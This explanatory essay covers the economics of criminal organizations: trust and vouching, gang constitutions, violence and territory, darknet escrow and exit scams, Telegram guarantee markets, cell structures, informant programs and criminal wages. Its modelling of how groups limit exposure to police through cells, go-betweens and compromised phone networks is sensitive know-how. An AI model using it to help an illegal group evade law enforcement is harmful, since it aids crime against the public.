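Relatives are easier to trust because they expect to know each other for life, and someone who cheats his brother may lose the rest of his family too. But a criminal has only so many relatives. Vouching lets him work with people outside the family, since anyone who introduces a stranger risks his own reputation if the stranger cheats. Vouching becomes less reliable with each introduction, however. If each person in a chain is right about the next one 90% of the time, three introductions in a row will all be right only about 73% of the time.

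Some cocaine suppliers take a hostage as security. In the example above, with δ at 0.7, a hostage worth about 7 to the dealer would keep him honest. Incriminating knowledge can have a similar effect, because two people who know about each other's crimes both have something to lose from a quarrel. But neither can hand the knowledge back after the deal, and either can later trade it to the police for a lighter sentence.

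### Written rules

Larger groups sometimes write their rules down. Leeson and Skarbek (2010), in *Criminal Constitutions*, cite research that found written constitutions in 22 of 37 street gangs. They argue that such rules ban behaviour that benefits one member at the group's expense, and let members know what to expect from each other. Clear rules also make punishment easier, because a member who objects to a theft knows that the others will recognize it as an offence and back him up.

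Caribbean pirate crews of the early 18th century averaged about 80 men, who came from many countries. Each crew wrote its own articles, and recruits had to swear to them before joining. The articles of Captain Bartholomew Roberts's crew banned gambling for money and required anyone drinking after eight in the evening to do it on the open deck, since drunken fights endangered the whole ship. A man who stole from a crewmate had his ears and nose slit and was put ashore. An elected quartermaster enforced most of the rules.

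La Nuestra Familia, a California prison gang that Hispanic inmates founded in the 1960s, needed more elaborate rules. Police estimates give it 400 to 600 members in prison and about 1,000 associates. Its constitution originally put one general in charge of ten captains, each in a different prison. If a member complained about his superiors, the general had to appoint at least three ordinary members to investigate. The captains could also remove the general, and they did so in 1978 after members learned that he was embezzling tens of thousands of dollars. He refused to step down or return the money, so the gang tried to kill him. He survived, but the gang expelled him and kept him on its hit list.

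Both groups had advantages that most illegal businesses lack. Pirates at sea and prisoners could not easily get away from their crewmates or gangs. Arrest may even strengthen a member's ties to a prison gang, because it sends him back to where the gang is strongest, whereas a drug wholesaler whose partner goes to prison usually has to find a new partner.

Leeson and Skarbek left it to later research to measure how much constitutions add to profits. They also thought that small groups of similar people who live close together would gain little from a constitution, because they can watch each other and agree on a punishment without one. This could explain why the small partnerships that run most illegal trades seldom seem to need one. A prosecutor could also use a written list of ranks and duties as evidence.

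### Violence

Criminals can use violence more easily than lawful firms can, because a victim who goes to the police has to explain what he was doing. But violence is a risky way to settle disputes. Leeson and Rogers point out in *Organizing Crime* that a group can refund a mistaken fine but cannot undo a mistaken killing. If every member may punish suspected cheats, one error can start a war. Leeson and Rogers therefore expected members to leave violence to a single boss, even though a boss with that much power can rob them, as the general of La Nuestra Familia did.

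Leeson and Rogers predicted that criminals would accept a boss where newcomers can enter a trade easily, because sellers there gain most from someone who can enforce fixed prices. New York bookmaking does not fit this prediction well. Almost anyone could become a bookmaker, yet an attempt to fix baseball odds collapsed within three weeks.

One reason, according to Reuter's National Institute of Justice essay, is that violence needs a target that is easy to find. A numbers retailer takes bets face to face, so many people know who and where he is. Telephone bookmakers are much harder to find because their agents meet a few customers at irregular times and places. An agent may also work with several bookmakers, so a gang that catches him still cannot tell whose bets he is taking. Under Prohibition, bars and beer trucks were easy to attack, and gangs in Chicago eventually divided up the bootlegging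 trade by territory. A marijuana dealer, by contrast, may see a customer less than once a month and needs no fixed place of business.

The cost of fighters is another obstacle. Reuter assumed that the larger side usually wins fights between city gangs and that many young men will fight for pay. Suppose control of a market is worth 1 million a year and each fighter costs 20,000. If the leading gang has 30 fighters, a rival can hire 31, take over and make 380,000. The leader is safe only with about 50 fighters, whose wages use up the million.

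Once a gang has a reputation for violence, its leader can profit by letting his force shrink and relying on that reputation. Rivals cannot tell how many fighters he still has, and their recruits want extra pay to face a feared gang. But the reputation also attracts the police. Federal investigators of illegal gambling and similar trades concentrated on the Mafia, and for a time seem to have judged their success by how many of its members they convicted. The reputation is also less effective in other cities, because people there are less likely to know anyone who saw what the gang did.

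Reuter accepted that violence had occasionally produced monopolies, but he thought few gang leaders could wait long enough for the investment to pay off. The Mafia apparently let newer gangs take over gambling, loansharking and drug sales in black and Hispanic neighbourhoods without a fight. His evidence for this was only anecdotal, but much of it came from police who tended to exaggerate the Mafia's power. Some mafias have made steadier use of their reputation by selling protection to other people.

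### Control of territory in Merseyside

More recent data come from Merseyside, the English county that includes Liverpool. *Criminal Property Rights Suppress Violence in Urban Drug Markets* (Campana, Giovannetti and colleagues, 2025) uses police records from January 2015 to April 2018 to study 134 organized crime groups across 180 areas of about 8,000 residents each. The records included 22,322 drug-related incidents and 626 cases of serious violence involving a member of one of the groups.

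The researchers used the number of recorded drug-dealing crimes to measure each area's revenue, and "streaks" to measure control. A streak lasts as long as members of a single group commit every recorded group-related crime in an area. Days with no such crimes do not break it.

Areas with more than 155 drug-dealing cases had the most groups and the most violence, and their streaks were relatively short. Areas with between 55 and 155 cases had a stable number of groups, little violence and long streaks. Areas with fewer than 55 cases had fewer active groups. Groups apparently controlled the middling markets and fought over the best ones.

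Campana and colleagues explain this with a model of how groups choose where to operate. A group scores each area by taking its revenue and subtracting a penalty, which is the cost of a clash divided by the chance that the area is free. Suppose a clash costs 10, the best area brings in 100 and a middling one brings in 70. If rivals leave the best area free only a fifth of the time, it scores 100 − 10/0.2 = 50. The middling area, if it is always free, scores 60, so the group operates there. If rivals become less active and the best area is free half the time, its score rises to 80, so the group moves there and sometimes runs into a rival.

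The model therefore predicts that police pressure that makes groups less active could increase violence in the richest areas. The study did not test this prediction, and its authors stress that their findings are descriptive. Police records also depend partly on where officers look. The streak measure may understate control in busy areas, because one recorded crime by an outsider ends a streak and busy areas have more recorded crimes. Despite these problems, the results fit Reuter's view that violence seldom secures the most valuable markets.

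### Selling to strangers online

Violence is of little use against someone whose name and address nobody knows. In the 2000s people sold stolen credit card numbers on open internet chat channels, and many sellers, known as rippers, took the money and delivered nothing. Herley and Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* that rippers in effect taxed every purchase.

They used this to explain why card numbers that seemed to give access to thousands of dollars sold for between 50 cents and $12. Suppose a number sells for $3.50 and a buyer can expect to steal $35 with a working one, after allowing for the fraud that banks block. A buyer who wants to double his money needs to get back an average of $7 per number, so he can accept a market where only one number in five is genuine. In that market, out of every 1,000 sales, honest sellers receive $700 and rippers receive $2,800.

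The 80% share for rippers follows from these assumptions, and nobody had measured it. None of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a completed sale. But there was other evidence of cheating. In one study, 22% of the card numbers people posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every real number passes.

Honest sellers had no good way to prove they were honest. An exposed ripper could return under a new nickname or accuse honest sellers of cheating. Herley and Florêncio expected capable criminals to avoid the open channels and keep dealing with partners who had delivered before. That would leave the channels to newcomers, people with few connections and the rippers who preyed on them. Relying on proven partners also brings back the limits of repeated dealing, since each new partner has to prove himself.

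### Escrow and exit scams

Darknet markets, which people reach through software that hides their location, give strangers more protection. They list many sellers and publish buyers' reviews. A seller with hundreds of good reviews would lose them if he changed his name, so he has something at stake even while anonymous. Many sites also offer escrow, holding the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. Silk Road, an early market, handled $216 million and AlphaBay about $1 billion, according to *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary for the British security think tank RUSI by Tom Robinson of the blockchain-tracing firm Elliptic.

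With escrow, buyers and sellers have to trust the site instead of each other. The condition for repeated dealing then applies to the site's administrators. Suppose a site handles 1 million in sales a day, charges a 4% fee and holds each payment for ten days. At any time it holds about 10 million, and it earns 400,000 every ten days. Ignoring running costs, the administrators gain more by stealing the balance if they think the chance of a shutdown in any ten-day period is above 4%, which means they expect the site to last less than 250 more days on average.

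Doubling sales would double both the fees and the balance, so growth by itself does not make theft more attractive. But a larger market is more likely to attract police attention, which shortens its expected life.

In an exit scam, a market's administrators close it without warning and keep the users' money. The tracing firm CipherTrace, quoted in CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin allure has darknet markets jumping to record highs (and scams)*, reported that Empire's administrators made around $30 million this way and that Evolution closed with $12 million of its users' bitcoin.

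A more recent case is Abacus, the largest Western darknet market that accepted Bitcoin, which went offline in July 2025. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* says the operators probably stole users' money but does not rule out a secret police seizure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts*, users began reporting trouble withdrawing money in late June. The administrator blamed a cyberattack and an influx of users from Archetyp, a market that police had seized on June 16. An exit scam would fit this timing, because the seizure gave Abacus's administrators reason to expect that they might be next, just as new customers were adding to the money they held.

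### Guarantee markets

The largest illegal online markets have operated through Telegram, a messaging app. Merchants on these Chinese-language "guarantee" markets sell stolen personal data, software and money laundering services to scammers. Each merchant leaves a deposit that the market can use to compensate customers if he fails to deliver, which gives him a reason to keep his agreements. Customers pay in USDT, a cryptocurrency that the company Tether issues and ties to the dollar.

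RUSI estimates that the largest of them, Huione Guarantee, handled at least $31 billion in payments from 2021 onward, over 140 times Silk Road's total. That figure is the full value of the transactions, so the market's own income was much smaller. Huione Guarantee belonged to a Cambodian conglomerate with close links to the country's ruling family. The group's payments business, Huione Pay, processed at least $103 billion in USDT. Stealing deposits would have put the group's other businesses at risk, so Huione probably had more reason to stay honest than an anonymous darknet administrator.

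Political connections did not protect Huione for long. In May 2025 FinCEN moved to label the group a major money laundering concern, and Telegram then banned thousands of its channels. Huione announced that its market was closing but told merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee. It had bought 30% of Tudou the previous December, according to American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down*. By Robinson's count, Tudou handled $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police.

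Huione Pay, another part of the Huione group, faced a run on deposits, and Cambodia's central bank then revoked its licence, according to ICIJ's *Cambodian payment processor freezes customer funds before regulators shut it down*. The group's chairman was extradited to China in April 2026. In June, American authorities seized a cloud computing account that had helped run Huione Guarantee, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group*.

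Many users moved to a competitor, Xinbi Guarantee. Telegram had also banned Xinbi's channels in May 2025, but Xinbi opened new ones. Telegram let those stay, arguing that guarantee markets helped Chinese users get around controls on moving money abroad. By 2026 Xinbi had more than half a million users and was handling $35 million a day.

The United States sanctioned Xinbi on September 9, 2026. The market had by then processed over $24 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reported that the government also seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets, partly with Tether's help. Telegram banned the market again. Xinbi's administrators told users they would switch to USDD, a cryptocurrency that is harder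 to seize. They had already begun moving merchants to another encrypted messaging app in 2025. Robinson told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch but would find it very difficult.

### Why a large escrow holder becomes a target

Escrow and public reviews can serve far more people than family ties or repeated dealing, because a newcomer has to trust only one market and doesn't need to know each seller. Escrow can therefore make an illegal market very large without making the businesses that trade on it any larger. Shortly before the sanctions, Xinbi had more than 4,600 vendors. One of them, a phishing and money laundering group called Tajin, also sold on another market, Dabai Guarantee, according to Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026).

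The escrow holder does have to grow, and growing exposes it to risks that most illegal businesses avoid. It needs a well-known name, has to be easy to find, and keeps large sums where thousands of customers can pay in. Police would need many investigations to catch 4,600 vendors one by one, but they can disrupt all of them by closing the market. Sites that store reputations have the same weakness. XSS, a Russian-language cybercrime forum with an estimated 50,000 registered users, lasted from 2013 until French and Ukrainian police moved against it in mid-2025, according to DarkOwl's *2025* (2026).

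Xinbi also depended on two chokepoints, Telegram and Tether. A chokepoint is a service with few lawful suppliers that an illegal operation cannot easily do without. The money seized in September equaled only about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade, so losing its Telegram channels may have hurt it more. Robinson thought dozens of similar markets were ready to take its place. Vendors who move to one of them will probably have to pay a new deposit and win customers' trust again.

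## Why does each added member raise the risk of exposure?

Police can disrupt thousands of vendors by targeting one escrow site. Any employee can be a similar weak point within an illegal business, because he can trade what he knows about the owner for lighter treatment.

Employees also endanger one another. In his National Institute of Justice essay, Reuter pointed out that an employee has most to fear from colleagues of the same or lower rank and cannot control how many of them the owner has him work with. As more people work at one site, each may want more pay for the added risk.

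### A simple model of size

Suppose a group has n members. Each brings in profit v a year, and each has a chance q every year of exposing the whole group, meaning that the authorities learn enough to arrest its members or seize its assets. If these risks are independent and exposure wipes out the year's profit, the group's expected profit is

v · n · (1 − q)^n.

This is largest when n is close to 1/q. The table uses a q of 5%. Its last column assumes that exposure also causes the leader a loss L, perhaps from years in prison, equal to ten members' yearly profit.

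| Members | Chance of a year without exposure | Expected profit | Expected profit if L = 10v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.95v | 0.45v |
| 10 | 60% | 6.0v | 2.0v |
| 20 | 36% | 7.2v | 0.8v |
| 40 | 13% | 5.1v | −3.6v |

A group of 19 that takes on a twentieth member earns about 5.3% more in a safe year, but its chance of having a safe year falls by 5%. The two effects cancel exactly, so expected profit stays the same. Each later member lowers expected profit, even though he earns as much as everyone else.

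A leader with more to lose should stop recruiting sooner. With the extra loss L, expected profit becomes (vn + L)(1 − q)^n − L, and the most profitable size falls by L/v. In this example, it falls from about 19.5 members to 9.5. If L were above 19.5v, the business would not be worth running at any size.

So far the leader has considered only one year's profit. A group of 20 would last about a year and a half on average, and a group of ten about two and a half years. Expected total profit until exposure is 11.2v for the group of 20, 14.9v for the group of ten and 19v for someone working alone. A patient criminal would therefore hire nobody unless the work needed more than one person, as smuggling and wholesaling often do.

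The model cannot predict the size of any real group, because nobody has measured q. If q were 1% instead of 5%, the best size for a single year would be about 100. The model also leaves out ways members help each other. *Evolutionary dynamics of organised crime and terrorist networks* (Martinez-Vaquero, Dolci and Trianni, 2019) simulated criminals whose arrest also brought punishment on their partners. Organizations could still spread if they were good enough at punishing criminals who worked alone.

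Exposure may not end a group. *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2024) models people who profit from crime only if they find willing partners for every role, such as production, distribution and management. In the model, when many people are already criminals, partners are easy to replace, so punishment harsh enough to stop groups from forming can fail to break up existing ones.

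Both of these studies are simulations, but some real-world evidence also contradicts the model. Among the imprisoned drug dealers whom Bouchard and Ouellet studied, those from larger organizations were not arrested any sooner than those from smaller ones. This may be because larger organizations limit what each member knows.

### Splitting the group into cells

A heroin wholesaler has to dilute his stock, and he can have an agent recruit the people who do it, so that few of them learn who he is. Reuter described how those who must deal with the wholesaler could go to a certain café every Thursday evening for instructions about a deal later that night, so they would know about it for only a few hours. Even in bookmaking, where sentences were light, people who had worked together for years might not know each other's names.

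Some groups go further and divide into cells whose members know only one another. Suppose the 20 members in the example form four cells of five, and each member can expose only his own cell. Each cell then has a 77% chance of surviving the year, and the group's expected profit rises from 7.2v to 15.5v. Cells would be worthwhile even if they halved what each member earned. The group could also keep adding cells without endangering the existing ones, so it would have no best size.

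Somebody has to connect the cells. Suppose one go-between in each cell knows the leader, and if police break up the cell, there is an even chance that he gives the leader away. The leader of four cells of five people then has a 62% chance of getting through the year, compared with 36% for an undivided group of 20. If the business ends when the leader is caught, the best number of cells is about eight, or 40 people. That is double the best size without cells, so cells raise the limit but don't remove it. If go-betweens always talked, the leader's chance with four cells would fall back to 36%.

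Reuter expected this kind of secrecy to be expensive. Small, scattered work groups cannot use large-scale production methods, and the same number of people cost more to manage when they are split up. An owner known to only a few managers can also supervise only as much of the business as those managers can handle.

### Who should know whom

Criminologists call this conflict between working together easily and keeping the work hidden the efficiency-security trade-off. Carlo Morselli and colleagues argued in 2007 that a group's choice depends on how soon it has to act. Drug traffickers need frequent deals to make money, so they accept more contact between members. A terrorist group can prepare a single attack for months or years, so it can limit that contact.

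*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) uses a mathematical model to work out who in a criminal group should know whom. In the model, a member who reveals incriminating information about himself gives someone else the power to punish him, which makes him more likely to cooperate. But if police catch the person who holds the information, they also catch the member who revealed it.

In one of their examples, a group has four members, A, B, C and D. The group gains 1 whenever a member reveals himself to another and loses 2 whenever police catch a member. A and B each have a 25% chance of being caught even if they reveal themselves to no one. If A reveals himself to B, this increases A's risk only because police might catch B when they would otherwise have missed A. The expected loss is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.38. That is less than the gain of 1, so A and B should each confide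 in the other.

Suppose C and D each have a 30% chance of being caught. If they confide in each other, the cost is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for each of them. If they confide in A instead, they are in danger whenever police catch A or B, which happens about 44% of the time. This raises the cost to 0.61, so the group should form two separate pairs.

If C and D each have a 60% chance of being caught, they should now confide in A rather than in each other. Confiding in each other adds an expected loss of 0.48, while confiding in A adds only 0.35, because police would probably have caught C and D anyway and A is less likely to be caught. This puts A at the center of a small hierarchy. More generally, Baccara and Bar-Isaac found that members who face similar risks should form pairs or tell each other nothing, and that a hierarchy works best when a few people are much safer than the rest.

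Police can therefore influence a group's structure by choosing whom to watch. If watching everyone equally would lead a group to form pairs, police can do better by ignoring one member completely. The group then forms a hierarchy around him, which cooperates less well than the pairs would have. If police look for criminal acts instead of watching particular people, the person at the center may take no part in the crimes. Baccara and Bar-Isaac thought this matched the Mafia, whose leaders tend to stay away from committing the crimes.

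### What a Sicilian network looked like

*Organizing Crime: an Empirical Analysis of the Sicilian Mafia* (Battisti, Lavezzi and Musotto, 2022) compares this theory with a real group. In December 2008, police arrested 99 men, mostly around Palermo, after a two-year investigation into an attempt to rebuild the Sicilian Mafia's governing commission. The researchers used the arrest warrant to map who had dealt with whom, based on recorded conversations, meetings, family ties and the prosecutors' descriptions.

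The researchers found 470 links among 97 of the men, about 10% of all possible links. The average member had nearly ten contacts. Two men with a contact in common were themselves linked about 41% of the time, compared with 53% in a computer-simulated network with similar distances between members. The researchers suggested that members might meet their contacts one at a time to keep those contacts from knowing each other.

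Investigators identified 14 of the men as bosses. Bosses had more contacts than other members on average, but they were less likely to be linked to one another. The best-connected man was a 31-year-old boss with 35 contacts. He was related to a more senior figure who had few contacts, and he apparently dealt with the rest of the organization on the relative's behalf. This fits Baccara and Bar-Isaac's prediction that an important member may hide behind a single trusted partner.

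However, one such pair in one investigation is weak support for a general theory. The simulated networks were not real lawful businesses, so the difference in structure may have causes other than secrecy. The warrant also covers only people the police had noticed. Some men were described in it as keeping in touch with the members of a district, and the researchers linked each of these men to every member they knew of there. The results held up when they varied this assumption.

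Senior bosses are the hardest to observe because they avoid telephones. Bernardo Provenzano, once the Sicilian Mafia's top boss, sent his orders on small paper notes. Battisti and colleagues thought the notes had helped him evade the police for nearly 40 years, until his arrest in 2006. Notes carried by hand are hard to intercept, but they are a slow way to run a large organization.

### Paying members to talk

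Whether a go-between gives up his leader depends partly on what the state offers him. In 1991, Italy began offering mafia members who cooperated with prosecutors lighter sentences and protection for themselves and their families. The results are some of the best evidence on how informants affect criminal organizations.

Earlier trials had shown how hard it was to convict mafiosi without insiders. In one trial in the late 1960s, a court convicted only ten of 114 defendants. In another, which began in 1969, all 64 defendants went free after the judge and jury received a letter threatening to kill them and their families. At the Palermo "maxi-trial" of the 1980s, two former members, Tommaso Buscetta and Salvatore Contorno, supplied most of the crucial evidence, and the court convicted 360 of 474 defendants. A 1982 law that made mafia membership itself a crime also helped the prosecutors.

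*Accomplice-Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2009) models the choice an arrested member faces. Suppose he has a 60% chance of a 20-year sentence, so his expected sentence is 12 years. If he would serve five years after cooperating, talking reduces his expected sentence by seven years, and he will talk unless he thinks revenge would be worse than seven years in prison. If his chance of conviction is only 30%, talking reduces it by just one year, and even a mild fear of revenge will keep him quiet.

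Witnesses' fear of retaliation is often justified. A seminar paper published by UNAFEI, a United Nations crime-prevention institute, describes two American cases. In one, killers murdered a witness's brother on the morning the witness was due to testify against the Mafia. In the other, a jailed drug boss arranged an arson attack that killed five members of a witness's family.

By the end of 2008, Italy was protecting 833 former mafia accomplices. Most had cooperated only after they came under investigation, and many of the most powerful bosses never did. Only about 100 had informed on the 'Ndrangheta, whose members are mainly blood relatives, compared with 294 on the Camorra of Naples.

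These patterns suggest treating q in the size model as the chance that police arrest a member multiplied by the chance that he then talks. With a 10% chance of arrest each year, q is 2.5% if a quarter of arrested members talk and 5% if half do. The best size for a single year is about 39 members in the first case and about 19 in the second. If only one in ten talks because of family loyalty, q is 1% and the best size is about 100. Kinship could therefore let a group grow much larger at the same risk, as long as it has relatives to recruit.

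Acconcia and colleagues used data from 95 Italian provinces to study the effects of the 1991 program. Mafia murders rose until 1991, when there were 719, then began to fall in 1992 and were down to 119 in 2007. A general fall in crime does not explain the change, because bank robberies, kidnappings not aimed at extortion, and murders in regions with little mafia activity all rose during the 1990s. They used murders as their measure because police learn of almost every case, whereas a rise in recorded drug crime could mean only that informants were reporting more of it.

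They also measured the ratio of cases prosecutors brought to cases police reported to them. Cooperating witnesses deal with prosecutors, so their information should raise this ratio. For mafia crimes, it rose by about 0.12 a year in the four southern regions where mafias were strongest. For ordinary criminal groups in the same regions, whose members could not get the lighter sentences, it rose by only 0.03.

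Fewer members also cooperated when acquittals were more common. In the ten court districts with the strongest mafias, when the acquittal rate for mafia defendants rose by ten percentage points, about one fewer member a year began to cooperate. The estimate was about three fewer using a method designed to account for the effect of cooperation on later verdicts. This supports the idea that members are more willing to talk when they expect to be convicted.

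The murder figures are the weakest part of this evidence, and Acconcia and colleagues called them inconclusive. In 1992 the Sicilian Mafia murdered Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, the judges who had prepared the maxi-trial, and the state responded with a much wider crackdown. Murders can also fall because rival clans have made peace, which may leave their businesses unharmed. The provincial data on prosecutions begin only in 1993, so they don't cover the period before the program.

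Lighter sentences can also help a criminal boss. A recruit who knows he can trade information for leniency expects a lighter punishment, so he may join for less money. Garoupa (1999), in *Optimal Law Enforcement and Criminal Organization*, found the same conflict in a model of plea bargaining, where deals could make a criminal business more or less profitable. In Acconcia and colleagues' model, a well-chosen reduction in sentences always lowers overall crime, but an overly generous one can increase it.

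A more serious objection is that people who are rewarded for accusing others may lie. Federal Bar Council Quarterly (2026) cites a 2005 Northwestern University study of 111 people exonerated in American death-penalty cases. In 51 cases, the conviction rested at least partly on witnesses with an incentive to lie. Not all of these witnesses were accomplices, and the study covered only convictions that had proved wrong, so it does not show how often cooperating witnesses lie.

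Italian courts cannot convict on an accomplice's word without evidence from an unrelated source. A 2001 reform gave cooperators six months to tell everything they knew, and the authorities then assessed their reliability before admitting them to the protection program. These rules make false convictions less likely, but also make it harder to convict a boss who has left little other evidence.

### When separate groups share a phone network

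EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, which seemed to offer cells a way to coordinate quickly without meetings or paper notes. It had about 60,000 users when French and Dutch police broke into its network in 2020. The police read messages for weeks before the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away. By mid-2023, Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 arrests from the operation.

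Many EncroChat users moved to a competitor, Sky ECC. By early 2021, Belgian, French and Dutch police had broken into that network too and could monitor about 70,000 of its users.

The FBI went further and secretly ran a phone network. A developer who had sold secure phones to criminals offered the agency a new model, ANOM, hoping for a lighter sentence. The phones sent the authorities a copy of every message. More than 300 criminal groups in over 100 countries used them, and police made over 800 arrests when they ended the operation in June 2021. The developer helped to expose hundreds of groups he had never dealt with, whereas an ordinary informant can expose only the people he knows about.

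Dividing a group into cells offers little protection if police break into the phone network it uses, because they can read every cell's messages at once. The group may still have good reason to join the network. If police have a 10% chance of breaking in each year, and a break-in would end the group's business, the phones need to raise its profit by only about 11% to make joining worthwhile. But when hundreds of groups join the same network, police can catch all of them with a single operation.

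Users also couldn't easily tell a safe network from a compromised one. After Sky ECC went down in March 2021, the number of active ANOM users rose from about 3,000 to 9,000.

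## Who works for criminals, and what must they be paid?

Anyone who joins an illegal business may later give evidence against it, so the owner has to pay for silence as well as work. The owner also has to find staff without most of the tools lawful employers use.

### Finding people to hire

An illegal business that advertised a job openly would attract the police, and applicants can't easily ask previous criminal employers for references. *The Storm Before the Calm* (Long, 2016) lists the dangers of hiring a stranger: he may be an undercover officer or a spy for another group, or the police may later turn him into an informer. Criminal groups therefore tend to recruit from particular families, ethnic groups or neighbourhoods. They often know a recruit's relatives, which makes their threats more believable.

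Recruiting from a small pool gets more expensive as a group grows. In Long's model, an organization recruits from a single neighbourhood whose residents differ in how willing they are to commit crimes. It cannot tell who is more willing, so it offers everyone the same terms. Suppose it pays ten members $500 a week and the next most willing resident wants $520. If it has to give everyone the raise, the eleventh member costs $720 a week, $520 for him and $20 more for each of the other ten. A lawful firm that can hire from a whole city has less of this problem, because one more vacancy barely affects the going wage.

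In Long's model, a criminal organization always shrinks when lawful jobs improve, but the members who stay are the ones most willing to commit crimes. A large organization may therefore ask each of them to commit more, and total crime can rise for a while before it falls. In London, police arrested known gang members in several neighbourhoods after the 2011 riots. A year later, residents said gang violence had increased, though a later report suggested it had since declined. One city's experience cannot confirm the model, but it shows why a group can shrink without becoming less harmful.

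In his National Institute of Justice essay, Reuter argued that illegal businesses have much less reason than lawful ones to train workers, since an arrest may remove either the worker or the boss. In lawful firms, beginners often accept low pay while they learn skills they could use anywhere, and the firm pays them more once they have skills that only it needs. This works only if both sides expect the job to last. Suppose training costs $10,000 and makes a worker worth $4,000 more a year. If a business loses half its staff at the end of each year, the average worker stays for two years and earns back only $8,000 of the cost.

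The workers available may not be very good either. Reuter mentions an undercover policeman who rose quickly in a numbers bank. The policeman explained that, among criminals, turning up on time at the right place made him an outstanding employee.

### Time, risk and loyalty

An illegal wage has to cover the worker's time, his risk and, if the owner wants him to keep quiet, his loyalty. Suppose a man could earn $25,000 a year lawfully, and the illegal job carries a 10% chance of arrest each year. If he would pay $60,000 to avoid arrest, he needs another $6,000 a year to make up for the risk.

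If the police arrest him, he may be able to get a lighter sentence by informing on his boss. Suppose the lighter sentence would be worth $20,000 to him. To keep him quiet, the job he hopes to return to has to be worth at least $20,000 more than his other choices. If he expects four more years of work, an extra $5,000 a year is enough, for a total wage of $36,000. If he expects only one more year, he needs the whole $20,000 at once, and the wage rises to $51,000. A business that nobody expects to last therefore has to pay higher wages or accept a greater risk that its workers will inform.

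The wages Reuter found were much closer to lawful ones. A clerk in a New York numbers bank might earn $200 a week in the mid-1970s, while a bank teller earned about $175 in 1977. The clerk got no fringe benefits, and his employer paid nothing towards social security or unemployment insurance, but he probably paid no tax on the money. The extra $25 a week had to cover both risk and loyalty. Reuter believed that most of an illegal wage was payment for risk, but he admitted that such modest pay made this claim more speculative than it seemed. Illegal betting carried light sentences, so these figures are a poor guide to what a heroin dealer would have to pay.

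An owner can also use fear to keep employees loyal, but he then has to pay people to carry out his threats. His other employees may also want more money, because he might punish them for something a colleague did. Even men with a reputation for violence could be reluctant to use it on their own staff. Angelo de Carlo, a New Jersey mafioso, suspected the manager of one of his numbers banks of cheating him. Recordings from a hidden microphone in de Carlo's office show that he often tried to find out whether he was right, but never punished the man.

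Loyalty costs less when the employees are relatives, and an owner can also treat a few trusted outsiders as part of his family. Reuter doubted that an owner could do this convincingly with a large staff.

### A drug gang's accounts

The best-known figures on pay inside a drug gang come from *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (Levitt and Venkatesh, 2000). Venkatesh, a sociologist, had spent years with a crack-selling gang in Chicago and obtained account books covering four years. According to *Freakonomics*, Levitt's 2005 book with Stephen Dubner, the local leader made about $66 an hour and his three officers about $7 each. The foot soldiers, who sold the drugs on the street, made about $3.30, which was less than the minimum wage.

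Foot soldiers also had about a one-in-four chance of being killed over the four years. If their pay had reflected only their time and risk, they would have earned far more than people in lawful jobs. Levitt and Venkatesh argued that they accepted low pay mainly because they hoped to be promoted, much as a young actor may wait tables for the chance of becoming a star.

Suppose a foot soldier could have earned $5 an hour lawfully. By joining the gang, he gives up $1.70 an hour for a chance to become leader, which pays $61 an hour more than his lawful job. If he would lead for as long as he had waited, he breaks even with a 2.8% chance of promotion, or about one in 36. The leader had between 25 and 75 foot soldiers at a time, so the actual odds may have been close to that. But this calculation leaves out the danger of death, which makes joining a very bad bet for anyone who values his life highly.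 Levitt and Venkatesh doubted that money alone could explain why people joined.

The gang could pay its foot soldiers so little only while they believed they might be promoted. In Managua, by contrast, people in the drug trade earned much more than the local median wage, partly because the trade there was less centralized.

### Why skilled people cost more

Most illegal businesses seem able to find ordinary workers. Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) knew of no case in which criminals had stayed out of a highly profitable drug market because they could not recruit enough people, but they did know of shortages of particular skills. Around 2000, for example, after the authorities shut down some major LSD producers, there were too few chemists who could make the drug in large amounts.

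Skilled people are harder to recruit partly because they have more to lose. Suppose a clerk could earn $25,000 a year lawfully and a programmer could earn $100,000, and each would face a 5% chance of conviction for each year of criminal work. Conviction costs each of them a year's lawful earnings. The clerk then finds similar work, but the programmer earns half his lawful pay for the next ten years because good employers avoid him. The expected loss for each year of criminal work is therefore $1,250 for the clerk, or 5% of his lawful pay, and $30,000 for the programmer, or 30% of his.

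The same reasoning applies to managers, since people who could run a large illegal business well could often earn a good living lawfully. Reuter therefore expected illegal businesses to choose simple structures that a less able manager could run. Such a business may stay small even if it has enough money and workers to grow. AI could weaken this limit if it did the skilled work, because the business would have less need to recruit people with lawful careers to lose.

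Cybercrime depends heavily on technical skills, and its employers advertise for them. *Come to the dark side* (2023), by the security company Kaspersky, studied job ads and résumés posted on 155 dark web forums from January 2020 to June 2022. Developer jobs made up 61% of the ads. Median pay for technical jobs ranged from $1,300 to $4,000 a month. Reverse engineers, who take software apart to learn how it works, had the highest median. One ad offered a developer $20,000 a month. Employers often set applicants a test task, which partly makes up for the lack of references.

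Most of these offers would not tempt an experienced American programmer, but they could look good in a country where lawful technical jobs are scarce or badly paid. Criminals can therefore pay a smaller premium for skill by hiring where people have less to give up. However, the ads show only what employers promised, and a worker whose anonymous boss does not pay him cannot sue. The best-paid jobs may also go unadvertised to people the employer already knows.

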